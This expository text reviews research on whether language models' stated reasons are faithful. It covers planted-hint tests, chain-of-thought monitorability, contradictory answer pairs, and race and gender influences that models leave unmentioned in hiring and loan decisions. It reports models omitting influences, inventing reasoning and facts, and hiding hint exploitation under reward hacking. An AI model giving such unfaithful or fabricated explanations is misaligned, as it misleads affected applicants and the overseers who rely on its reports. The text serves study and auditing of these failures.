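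An unfaithful explanation need not be a lie. The shoppers believed what they said, and we need not suppose that Haiku was hiding its method. But the comparison doesn't show that people and models are equally unreliable at explaining themselves. Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which people's reported weights correlated with their actual ones at about 0.80, slightly higher than for the trained models, although other studies found people much less accurate. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and says that she carried the 1 is normally right, because she wrote it down.

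Institutions have long known that officials may misstate their reasons, so they keep files, require second signatures and allow appeals. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a single model still needs those checks, and perhaps stronger ones, because the same unmentioned factor can influence the model's decision on every applicant.

A tester can give the model the same file again with one fact changed and, unlike the loan officer, the model will have no memory of the first decision. Testers can therefore check a stated reason against the model's behaviour even when they can't inspect its internal computation.

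### Which internal states a model can report

People can describe a plan to go shopping but not how they keep their balance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this kind of contrast to introduce research on whether language models have a similar division. If they do, a model might be able to report some of its processing accurately but have no access to the rest.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, a tool they developed to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The lens measures how a pattern of internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

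Researchers found that Claude can report what is in the J-space, hold a concept there on request and use the space for intermediate reasoning steps that it doesn't write down. Once "France" is active there, for instance, the model can go on to the country's capital, currency or continent. But most of what the model does, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, bypasses the J-space. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

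This may explain the addition case. If Haiku's estimate and its lookup of the last digit are automatic in the way that grammar is, it would have nothing to report and would have to rely on what people say about sums. This is a guess, because the addition study came more than a year earlier and used a different tool.

The theory behind the comparison comes from research on human consciousness. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists, discusses how well the theory fits. They aren't entirely detached reviewers, because they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey during the work, and some of the experiments were run in response. Whether Claude is conscious doesn't affect whether its explanations are faithful, because a report can be accurate without any experience behind it.

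It would matter more to a refused applicant whether the reason in her letter was in the J-space when the model decided. If "debt" was absent, that would cast doubt on a letter that gave her debts as the reason, although the model might have used them automatically. The letter could still be wrong even if "debt" was present, because the model might have been ready to mention her debts while something else in the file, such as the hour she applied, determined the decision without passing through the J-space.

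## Planted hints: how often reasoning models admit what influenced them

In the cosine problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer without mentioning it. Tracing one such case inside a model takes hours, so researchers use a quicker test to estimate how common these cases are. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. An unverbalised influence is a factor that changes a model's decisions but is missing from its stated reasons.

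Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that their hints included attributing an answer to an authority figure and arranging the answers to worked examples in a pattern. These hints systematically changed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

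### Counting the mentions

The usual score is a fraction, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines in symbols. In words, it is

score = switches to the hinted answer where the explanation credits the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that names a wrong option the model didn't choose. The model switches to the hinted option on 240 questions, switches to one of the other two options on 80, and keeps its original answer on 680. In 60 of the 240 switches to the hinted option, the chain of thought cites the hint as a reason for the answer. The score is 60/240, or 25 percent.

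Some of those 240 switches would have happened without the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The 80 switches to the other two options average 40 per option, so if chance switches are spread evenly, about 40 of the switches to the hinted option were also due to chance. That leaves about 200 that the hint caused, and the corrected score is 60/200, or 30 percent.

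The assumption of an even spread fails if the hint names the correct answer, since a model that got a question wrong once may well get it right on a second attempt. *CRoS* (2026) avoids this problem by using only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The questions are also open-ended, so a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by luck. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) measures chance more directly by running each question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each hint, for two of its three small models. If a model chose option B in 5 percent of runs without the hint and 35 percent with it, the hint would account for the increase of 30 percentage points.

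### Anthropic's test of two reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using multiple-choice exam questions, some in graduate-level science. The six types of hint were an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, grading code that accepted only one answer, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access.

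Young reports that Claude acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and R1 in 39 percent. In the other cases the models omitted the hint, but what they wrote may still have been true. For example, if a professor recommends option B, a model may argue for B using only true facts from the question and never mention the professor. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason for the omission, because the chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

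Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers made models modestly more likely to admit using the hints, but the improvement then levelled off. When the training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines this process during training. A model practised arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75 percent of the time, so it could score about 75 percent by copying them. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them. The paper calls this omission a "completeness failure". Four modified training methods made mentions much more common, so low rates are not inevitable.

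### Twelve open models

Young extended the test to twelve models he classes as open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. He used 498 questions and the same six types of hint, and the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer, and a passing mention did not count.

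By this standard, the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of cases overall. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models of the same size, 32 billion weights, scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed, so neither figure should be quoted as the rate at which R1 discloses what influenced it.

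The choice of judge can change the result even when the chains of thought stay the same. Young's second method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. For the hint from a professor, this method gave an acknowledgment rate of 97.3 percent, compared with 53.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Most of the chains of thought evidently named the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified almost half of them as showing no sign that the answer depended on his opinion. Young also counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, so any chance switches would make the measured rates too low.

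Users often see only a model's final answer, not its chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words such as "professor" or "unauthorized" in 10,506 cases where the same models had followed a misleading hint. Such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 percent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent.

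| Source of the hinted answer | Chain of thought relied on the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint words in the chain of thought but not in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model's supposed earlier answer** | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| **A professor's opinion** | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| **An answer key in the metadata** | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| **The automated grading system** | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| **Unauthorised access to the answer key** | 79.4% | 62.7% |

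Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that relied on social pressure. Young suggests this may be because developers train models to flag ethical violations. But even when the hint involved unauthorised access, the models usually didn't mention it in their final answers.

The keyword counts are rough. One keyword for the hint about a supposed earlier answer is "consistent", which a long chain of thought could easily contain for other reasons. At least one keyword for this hint appeared in about 83 percent of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only 35.5 percent of the chains of thought relied on the hint. Part of that gap arises because relying on a hint is a stricter criterion than containing a keyword.

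The most extreme case was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, where hint words appeared in 93 percent of the chains of thought but in none of the 819 answers. Young calls such results suppression. But a short answer to an exam question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and the prompts, as he describes them, asked only for an answer, not what had influenced it.

### The newest models

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A model might use a hint only because it can't answer the question, so they gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer without one. They measured how often the model gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer when there was no hint.

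With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. This is an omission rate for all questions, so it isn't comparable with Young's figures, which cover only the cases where the answer changed. It may also be too high for some models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show outsiders only summaries of their newest models' chains of thought, and a summary can leave out a mention of the hint. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning (how well an observer can detect the model's behaviour from its chain of thought) had decreased.

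### Is an omission a falsehood?

Many researchers treat the chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. It argues against this practice, and much of the evidence for its position comes from hint tests.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A language model's computation is spread over many parts that work at the same time, so any readable account has to leave things out. They argue that omitting the hint doesn't prove the rest of a chain of thought untrue, though they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

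The researchers tested mainly three small models, and by the usual score at least 80 percent of the chains of thought were unfaithful. Many of those same chains of thought passed other tests. For example, when the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 percent of these unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent for one model. Where the answer changed, the chain of thought had at least affected it.

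Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought would mention the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs that ended in the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For one model, Google's gemma-3-4b-it, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90 percent. The paper concludes that much apparent unfaithfulness is consistent with incompleteness.

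This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula gives a higher value for larger k whenever some runs mention the hint and others don't. If 2 of 10 runs mention it, the chance of at least one mention is 20 percent with one attempt and about 78 percent with five. A model that mentioned the professor at random in 13 percent of its runs would reach 89 percent with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava point out that repetition barely helped the small models with hints in metadata or visual patterns, and argue that if mentions were random, repetition would have raised the rate for every hint. But the rate would also stay nearly flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints. A refused applicant gets only one letter, so the rate for a single attempt is the relevant one in practice.

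Their analysis of cause and effect is more persuasive. They measured how a hint affects the probability p of the hinted answer by two routes:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original chain of thought) − p(question, original chain of thought)

indirect effect = p(question, hinted chain of thought) − p(question, original chain of thought)

The model writes the original chain of thought without the hint, and the hinted one with the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose p is normally 10 percent. If adding only the hint raises p to 25 percent, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If swapping in only the hinted chain of thought raises p to 40 percent, the indirect effect is 30 points.

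For the hint from a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The chains of thought carried part of the hint's influence, so they weren't just justifications for an answer that was already fixed. But this doesn't show that the reasons in them were true, because a bad argument that the model made up to reach the professor's answer could also have an indirect effect, as long as it made that answer more likely.

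*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a plausible account of such cases. A hint may influence individual choices as the model reasons, producing a chain of thought that seems sound at every step. If a loan file contained a colleague's note recommending refusal, a model might dwell on the applicant's debts and say little about her savings. Everything it wrote about the debts could be true, and a reader looking for logical errors would find none.

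Zaman and Srivastava are right that nobody should expect a complete list of influences. But the hint in these tests is important, because without it the model would probably have given a different answer. If the colleague's note changed the decision but the applicant's letter mentions only her debts, the letter contains nothing false, yet she doesn't know what to contest.

### Two answers that contradict each other

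Other experiments have found models giving reasons that are false or that they apply only when those suit their answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions without planted hints, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They asked the two questions in separate conversations and looked for models that answered yes to both or no to both.

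Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always denied that the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. The same reasoning leads to a yes when the question is reversed to ask whether the salt flat is south of the river. But the model answered no to that question too in 126 of 200 runs, this time arguing that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents.

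The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its mistakes matched its general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5 percent of pairs. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

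Earlier versions of the study reported rates between 3.2 and 19.6 percent, but these fell when the researchers removed more ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2 percent of the questions are still ambiguous. That is higher than the best models' contradiction rates, so the few contradictions found in those models may come from ambiguous questions.

In about half of the contradictory pairs, the model changed a fact instead of its argument. For example, it might give different release dates for a film in the two conversations, so that the same answer seemed right both times. The model may have made up a date to fit its answer, but the wording of a question may also affect which date it recalls. In that case, the wrong date would have produced the wrong answer, and the explanation would be faithful.

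In about another 18 percent of pairs, the model used the same facts but switched its argument. Faulty recall can't explain that, so these pairs are better evidence of invention. The researchers also found signs of the lean towards yes or no in models' internal states before the reasoning began.

They found a different kind of invention in mathematics. One problem was to find every whole number n for which some positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its long chain of thought, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger n. Its final answer was correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step to be obviously invalid.

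The hint test can also reveal invented reasoning if researchers read what a model writes instead of mentioning the hint. Dhoot and colleagues did this for OLMo-3, a model whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. The version trained on example answers followed simple hints most often but was also the most likely to acknowledge them. It often worked out the right answer, wrote that the hint gave a different one, and then wrote that it would follow the hint.

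The next stage trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers. The model then followed hints less often, but when it did follow one, it tended to write a new argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. Later reinforcement learning made it follow even fewer hints but didn't make it as open about them as it had been before. These results come from one family of models, but they fit the earlier suggestion that training on people's preferences rewards convincing explanations whether or not they are faithful.

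### Hints that take work to use

The simple hints in these tests reveal the answer, so a model can use them without writing anything down. The results differ greatly when the model has to work the answer out. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for hard tasks rather than a model's account of itself.

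METR gave three models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so guessing was impractical. Some clues were themselves puzzles, such as an answer hidden in a calculation. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decipher without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps of deciphering it.

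This standard is less strict than the one in the hint test, because showing the steps is enough. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a chain of thought passes if it performs the calculation, even if it claims to have seen part of it in a dream. That suits METR's purpose, which is to detect unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't help a person who needs the real reason, because the dream is made up.

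METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and judge whether the other model had used a clue. It recognised 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those without. If only 100 of 10,000 runs involved a clue, it would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 376, so roughly four out of five flags would be false.

The runs with clues were also unusually easy to recognise, because they ended in correct answers to problems the model couldn't solve without them. A missing or nonsensical derivation would show that the model had used a clue, but a loan refusal has no similar sign. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and it acknowledges that this may have led them to mention the clues more often than usual.

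Dhoot and colleagues found a similar effect with newer models and without such a prompt. Their complex hints gave the answer through a calculation. For most of the eleven models, the rate at which they followed these hints without acknowledging them fell close to chance. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 38 percentage points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often but almost always disclosed them. The experiment doesn't show whether models were unable to work out the hints or became less inclined to follow them once they had to reason about them in writing.

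Models often wrote out their use of a complex hint even when they could have worked it out without doing so. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training, and they warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a chain-of-thought monitor.

An applicant's name or the time she applied can influence a model without the model writing out any reasoning. In this respect, such facts are more like the simple hints, which models often failed to mention, than like METR's puzzles.

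## Language models as recruiter and loan officer: influences missing from the stated reasons

Employers already use language models to screen job applications, and the name on a CV can sway a model's decision without the model mentioning it. Researchers have long tested human employers by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing how often it leads to an interview. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) uses this method to test language models for the same influence.

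The experiments used up to 120 real CVs of IT workers. Only the name and pronouns on each CV changed, to signal a Black or White, male or female applicant. A model then answered yes or no on whether the employer should interview the candidate. Any systematic difference in interview rates must therefore come from the names and pronouns.

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove such differences. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and disfavouring disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the longest argued over several paragraphs that favouring any race only replaces one bias with another.

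The instructions worked with a bare prompt. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta as the employer, all seven models tested this way favoured Black applicants, by averages ranging from 2 percentage points (Google's Gemma-2 27B) to 12 (Mistral Small 24B, which had shown a difference of only 2 with the bare prompt). The models also favoured women, usually by less.

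The wording of the instruction affected the results in ways that would be hard to predict. Mistral's acceptance rates for Black and White names differed by 4 percentage points with the warning about legal consequences and by 15 with the instruction to check for hidden assumptions. With the latter instruction, it accepted 36 percent of the CVs under White names and 51 percent of the same CVs under Black names.

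Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed most of the difference, although a gap of about 4 percentage points remained for GPT-4o in the raw data. The difference returned when the prompt added that only the top 10 percent of candidates should get an interview. Under one instruction, GPT-4o then accepted about 6 percent of White applicants and 13 percent of Black applicants, which made Black applicants about twice as likely to be accepted.

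The preference persisted when the researchers deleted every passage about diversity, an obvious possible cause because Meta's careers page mentions people from all backgrounds. It also persisted when they used a page from Palantir for a job in Texas. Other tests don't always find a preference in the same direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a preference for women as widespread, but suggests that it may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered wording in the job description.

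Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. In another version of their experiment, Karvonen and Marks used anonymous CVs and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or had mostly White students (Georgetown or Emory). Four openly available models favoured the Black colleges by averages of 2 to 8 points. A college is a legitimate entry on a CV, but it also carries information about race that the employer meant to remove, just as the length of a credit history partly reveals age.

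### What the models wrote

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o read them. They looked only at settings where the decisions showed a statistically significant bias, and none of the reasons there mentioned race or gender.

They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes a longer chain of thought, in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when the name and pronouns changed. It did not acknowledge race or gender in any of its chains of thought for these CVs.

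In the published example, the applicant has about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. Under the name Tamika Williams, the applicant gets an interview. The chain of thought includes two weaknesses, a lack of private-sector experience and a poorly presented CV, but ends with the conclusion that the skills are transferable. Under the name Todd Baker, the applicant has the same strengths and weaknesses but is rejected, with the weaknesses given as the reason.

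Each text would pass as a careful assessment, and a recruiter could defend either conclusion. The inconsistency appears only when someone reads the two texts together, as with the model that gave two incompatible arguments about a river and a salt flat.

### Editing race and gender in the model's internal states

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing the internal states of the four open models. Their method relies on finding a direction, a set of weights u that turns the long list of numbers in a state v into one reading, v·u. The calculation is the same weighted sum that a scorecard uses. For race, the edit works as follows:

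1. Run the model on short invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that differ in the person's race. At each layer, average the states for each group to get r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, so that the most variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This is u.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the two groups' readings, b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
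4. While the model reads a real CV, replace every state v, in every layer and at every token, with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the average reading is 4 for White applicants and 10 for Black applicants, so the midpoint is 7. The edit lowers a state's reading from 9.5 to 7, or raises it from 4.2 to 7. Later layers then get the same reading for every applicant, but can still use the parts of the state that represent experience or qualifications. The researchers made the same edit for gender.

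With Meta as the employer, the edit reduced Mistral's average racial difference from about 12 points to less than 1. Across all the models and settings tested, the average stayed below 2.5 points. These averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Mistral's four results after the edit were 3.2 and 1.8 points in favour of White applicants and 0.9 and 1.8 in favour of Black applicants. The largest single difference after the edit was 5.4 points, for gender in Gemma-3 12B, up from 3.6 before the edit.

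The matched CVs had already shown that names caused the difference. The edit adds evidence about how, much as suppressing a feature tested the two paths in Haiku's addition. This evidence matters most for the colleges, because Howard and Georgetown differ in prestige and other ways besides race. The researchers derived the direction from invented scenarios unrelated to these colleges, yet neutralising it cut Mistral's college difference from about 8 points to 1. If the model had been responding only to prestige, an edit aimed at race should have left most of the difference in place.

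That argument assumes the edit changes little besides race and gender, which is more convincing for some models than for others. With the longest instruction, Mistral accepted 40 percent of White and 53 percent of Black applicants before the edit, and 36 and 38 percent after it. Gemma-3 12B, with the short legal reminder, went from 43 and 56 percent to 72 and 73. Removing a bias would not by itself lift both groups far above the favoured group's earlier rate, so the edit must have disturbed something else. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test also fell by 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 for Mistral.

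The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not apply it to Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o, the models whose written reasons they had examined.

### Searching for influences nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for unstated influences that doesn't require choosing the factors beforehand. They use "bias" for any systematic effect of a factor on decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

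The search begins by sorting the applications into ten groups of similar texts and taking three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a decision. Another model rewrites applications in two versions, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model rejects factors whose rewrites change too much besides the factor itself. The model under test then decides on both versions and gives its reasons.

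What counts is the pairs in which the decision flips. If a factor makes no difference, flips should go in each direction about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

statistic = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of pairs in which only the version with the factor was approved, and b is the number in which only the other version was. Suppose that a is 80 and b is 40 in a test of 1,000 pairs. The factor raised the approval rate by 4 percentage points, and the statistic is (80 − 40)²/(80 + 40), or about 13.3. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 3 times in 10,000.

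The search tests dozens of factors, so it needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5 percent. If 80 factors had no effect, about four would still pass at 5 percent by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of factors, which gives 0.05/80, or about 6 in 10,000. The 80–40 split passes this threshold. A split at least as uneven as 73–47 would occur by luck about 2 percent of the time, so a 73–47 split would count as a discovery if only one factor were tested, but it fails here.

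The search also drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30 percent of its responses. It checks this once at the start, using the unaltered applications, and again at each stage, using the flipped pairs. To save computation, it starts with about 200 applications and doubles the number only for factors that still look promising.

### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 hiring cases built from real CVs, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table gives the largest effect for each kind of unmentioned factor, in percentage points. The search often tested several versions of the same factor, for example by changing either pronouns or first names.

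| | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | Black 3.3 | Female 2.1, good English 3.5, formal tone 3.3 | Minority 5.8 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | Female 5.0 | Good English 4.8, formal tone 4.4 | Minority 5.1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Female 2.9 | Female 2.8, good English 2.1 | Female 4.3 |
| **GPT-4.1** | Female 3.0, Black 3.4 | Female 1.7 | Female 2.7, minority 2.9 |
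| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | Black 3.1 | Female 2.1 | None found |
| **QwQ-32B** | Female 3.7, Black 5.1, Spanish 4.0 | Female 2.2, minority 2.2 | Female 6.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | Female 5.1, Black 3.7 | Minority ethnicity 6.0, minority religion 3.7 | Minority 4.6 |

Every gender effect favoured women and every ethnic effect favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for the opposite bias, but they have no direct evidence for this.

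The largest effect on loan decisions came from Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of applications, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 and a low credit score wants to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application calls him Caucasian, Claude rejects him on the grounds that the income is implausible for a janitor and may be fraudulent. When it calls him African American, Claude approves the loan on the grounds that the same income is strong. Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7 percent of the responses where changing it flipped the decision.

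Most of the influences did show up in the stated reasons. On loans, 99 factors significantly affected QwQ-32B's decisions, and the search dropped 96 of them because the model cited them. For a related model without the same reasoning training, the search dropped 104 of 107, so that training made no visible difference. Whether a model mentions a factor can depend on the task. Good English went unmentioned in loan decisions, but in hiring it had a much larger effect, 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79 percent of its responses.

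But this filter sets a low standard for disclosure. A factor cited in 40 percent of the flipped cases counts as mentioned, even though it is missing from the other 60 percent. A factor also counts as mentioned if the model dismisses it. Grok's explanations include far more comments on applicants' backgrounds than the other models' do, and some of them note ethnicity but describe it as irrelevant to a loan. If ethnicity nevertheless changed the decision, the stated reason would be false, but the search would still count ethnicity as mentioned. Grok's short list in the table therefore doesn't prove that it is less biased.

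### How far to trust the effects

The loan and admissions results come from invented applicants, some of whom were odd, such as the well-paid janitor. The prompts also asked for a general judgement, whereas a real bank would probably supply a lending policy and verified figures. The hiring task used real CVs but only one job.

The rewrites can also change more than they should. In the example for formal tone, an applicant wants money for a holiday. The casual version mentions relaxing and having a great time, while the formal version mentions a much-needed break with his family. Gemma 3 27B rejected the first and approved the second, but the mention of family may have affected the decision as much as the tone did. The researchers followed up on the Spanish result with a small test of other languages. French and German had little effect, which suggests that the models were responding to an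 ethnic association more than to language skills, though the samples were too small to settle it.

Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds because the strict threshold excludes borderline cases. That is a good reason to think there are more unmentioned influences than they found, but it doesn't mean the reported effects are too small. Effects that only just pass a strict threshold often do so partly by chance, so their measured sizes are more likely to be too large.

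To check the search against known answers, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a secret bias in each of 40 tests. The search found the bias in 34 of them and got its direction right every time. It can only find influences that a person or a model has proposed.

### One refusal and a thousand

Effects of this size are almost impossible to see in a single decision. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 loan files through the model twice, once with a trait and once without, and the model approves 560 files with the trait and 500 without it. This could happen if adding the trait changed 80 rejections to approvals and 20 approvals to rejections, and left the other 900 decisions the same.

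Suppose the woman whose bank's refusal letter said her debts were too high lacks the trait. She is one of 500 refused applicants, 80 of whom would have been approved with the trait. If she knows nothing else, there is a 16 percent chance that she is one of the 80. She can't find out from the letter, because her debts really are high and the same statement could be true of most of the 420 people the model would have refused anyway.

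Seeing the model's decision on a second copy of her file with the trait added would not help her much. If the model approved that copy, the trait might be the cause, or the model might have drawn a different token by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response for each version at a temperature of 0.7, so some of their flipped pairs, perhaps including the janitor's, must be due to chance. Their evidence is the imbalance between flips in the two directions over many pairs, and the individual examples only illustrate it.

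An average effect of 6 points could also mean either that the trait decides a few cases and has no effect on the rest, or that it raises every applicant's chance of approval from 50 to 56 percent. In the second case, nobody could identify the applicants who were denied loans because of the trait. A tester would need to run each version of one applicant's file roughly 1,100 times to detect a change that small.

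With 80 flips one way and 20 the other, McNemar's statistic is 36, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven in only about two of every billion audits. The auditor can say with confidence that the trait affects the bank's decisions, and roughly by how much, but can't say which applicants it harmed. A refused applicant knows that the decision harmed her but can't show what caused it. The audit would support a complaint about the bank's system far better than a claim that the trait caused her refusal.

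An audit also needs many pairs to detect small effects. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that, if a fifth of the pairs flip, even 1,600 pairs can reliably detect only effects of about 4.6 points or more at a significance threshold of 1 in 1,000. With 200 pairs, the effect would have to be 13 points, larger than any in the table, so a small audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is fair.

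Reading thousands of stated reasons cannot replace varying the files. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in the written thoughts and the outputs of five models, and found a correlation between the two below 0.6 in most cases. A human reviewer may not notice the bias either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with the help of simulated models that preferred some races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the models' recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

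The reasons become useful when an auditor can compare them in pairs. In the two responses about the janitor, the model doubted an income in one and praised the same income in the other. A real applicant would receive only one response and so couldn't make this comparison.

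## One loan refusal by a language model, tested for faithfulness

Researchers have four main ways to test whether the reason a language model gives for a single decision is faithful. They change the input, use the explanation to predict other decisions, change the written reasoning, or remove part of that reasoning from the model's weights.

Suppose the bank in the scorecard example replaces its scorecard with a language model and gives it the same imaginary applicant's file. She uses 80 percent of her credit limit and has paid late, and the file records that she applied at three in the morning. The model refuses the loan and explains that she is using too much of her available credit.

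### Changing the file

The bank can change the fact the model cited and see whether the decision also changes. Because the model samples its answer at random, the bank runs each version of the file 200 times.

| Version of the file (invented figures) | Refusals in 200 runs | Change in refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Unaltered** | 180 | |
| **Credit use of 30 percent instead of 80** | 110 | −35 points |
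| **Application at three in the afternoon** | 120 | −30 points |
| **Two more years in her job** | 176 | −2 points |
| **One comma removed** | 174 | −3 points |

The stated reason passes the test because lowering her credit use cuts the refusal rate by 35 points, so credit use influences decisions on this file. If each version had been run only once, the result would have changed from refusal to approval only about 40 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.45).

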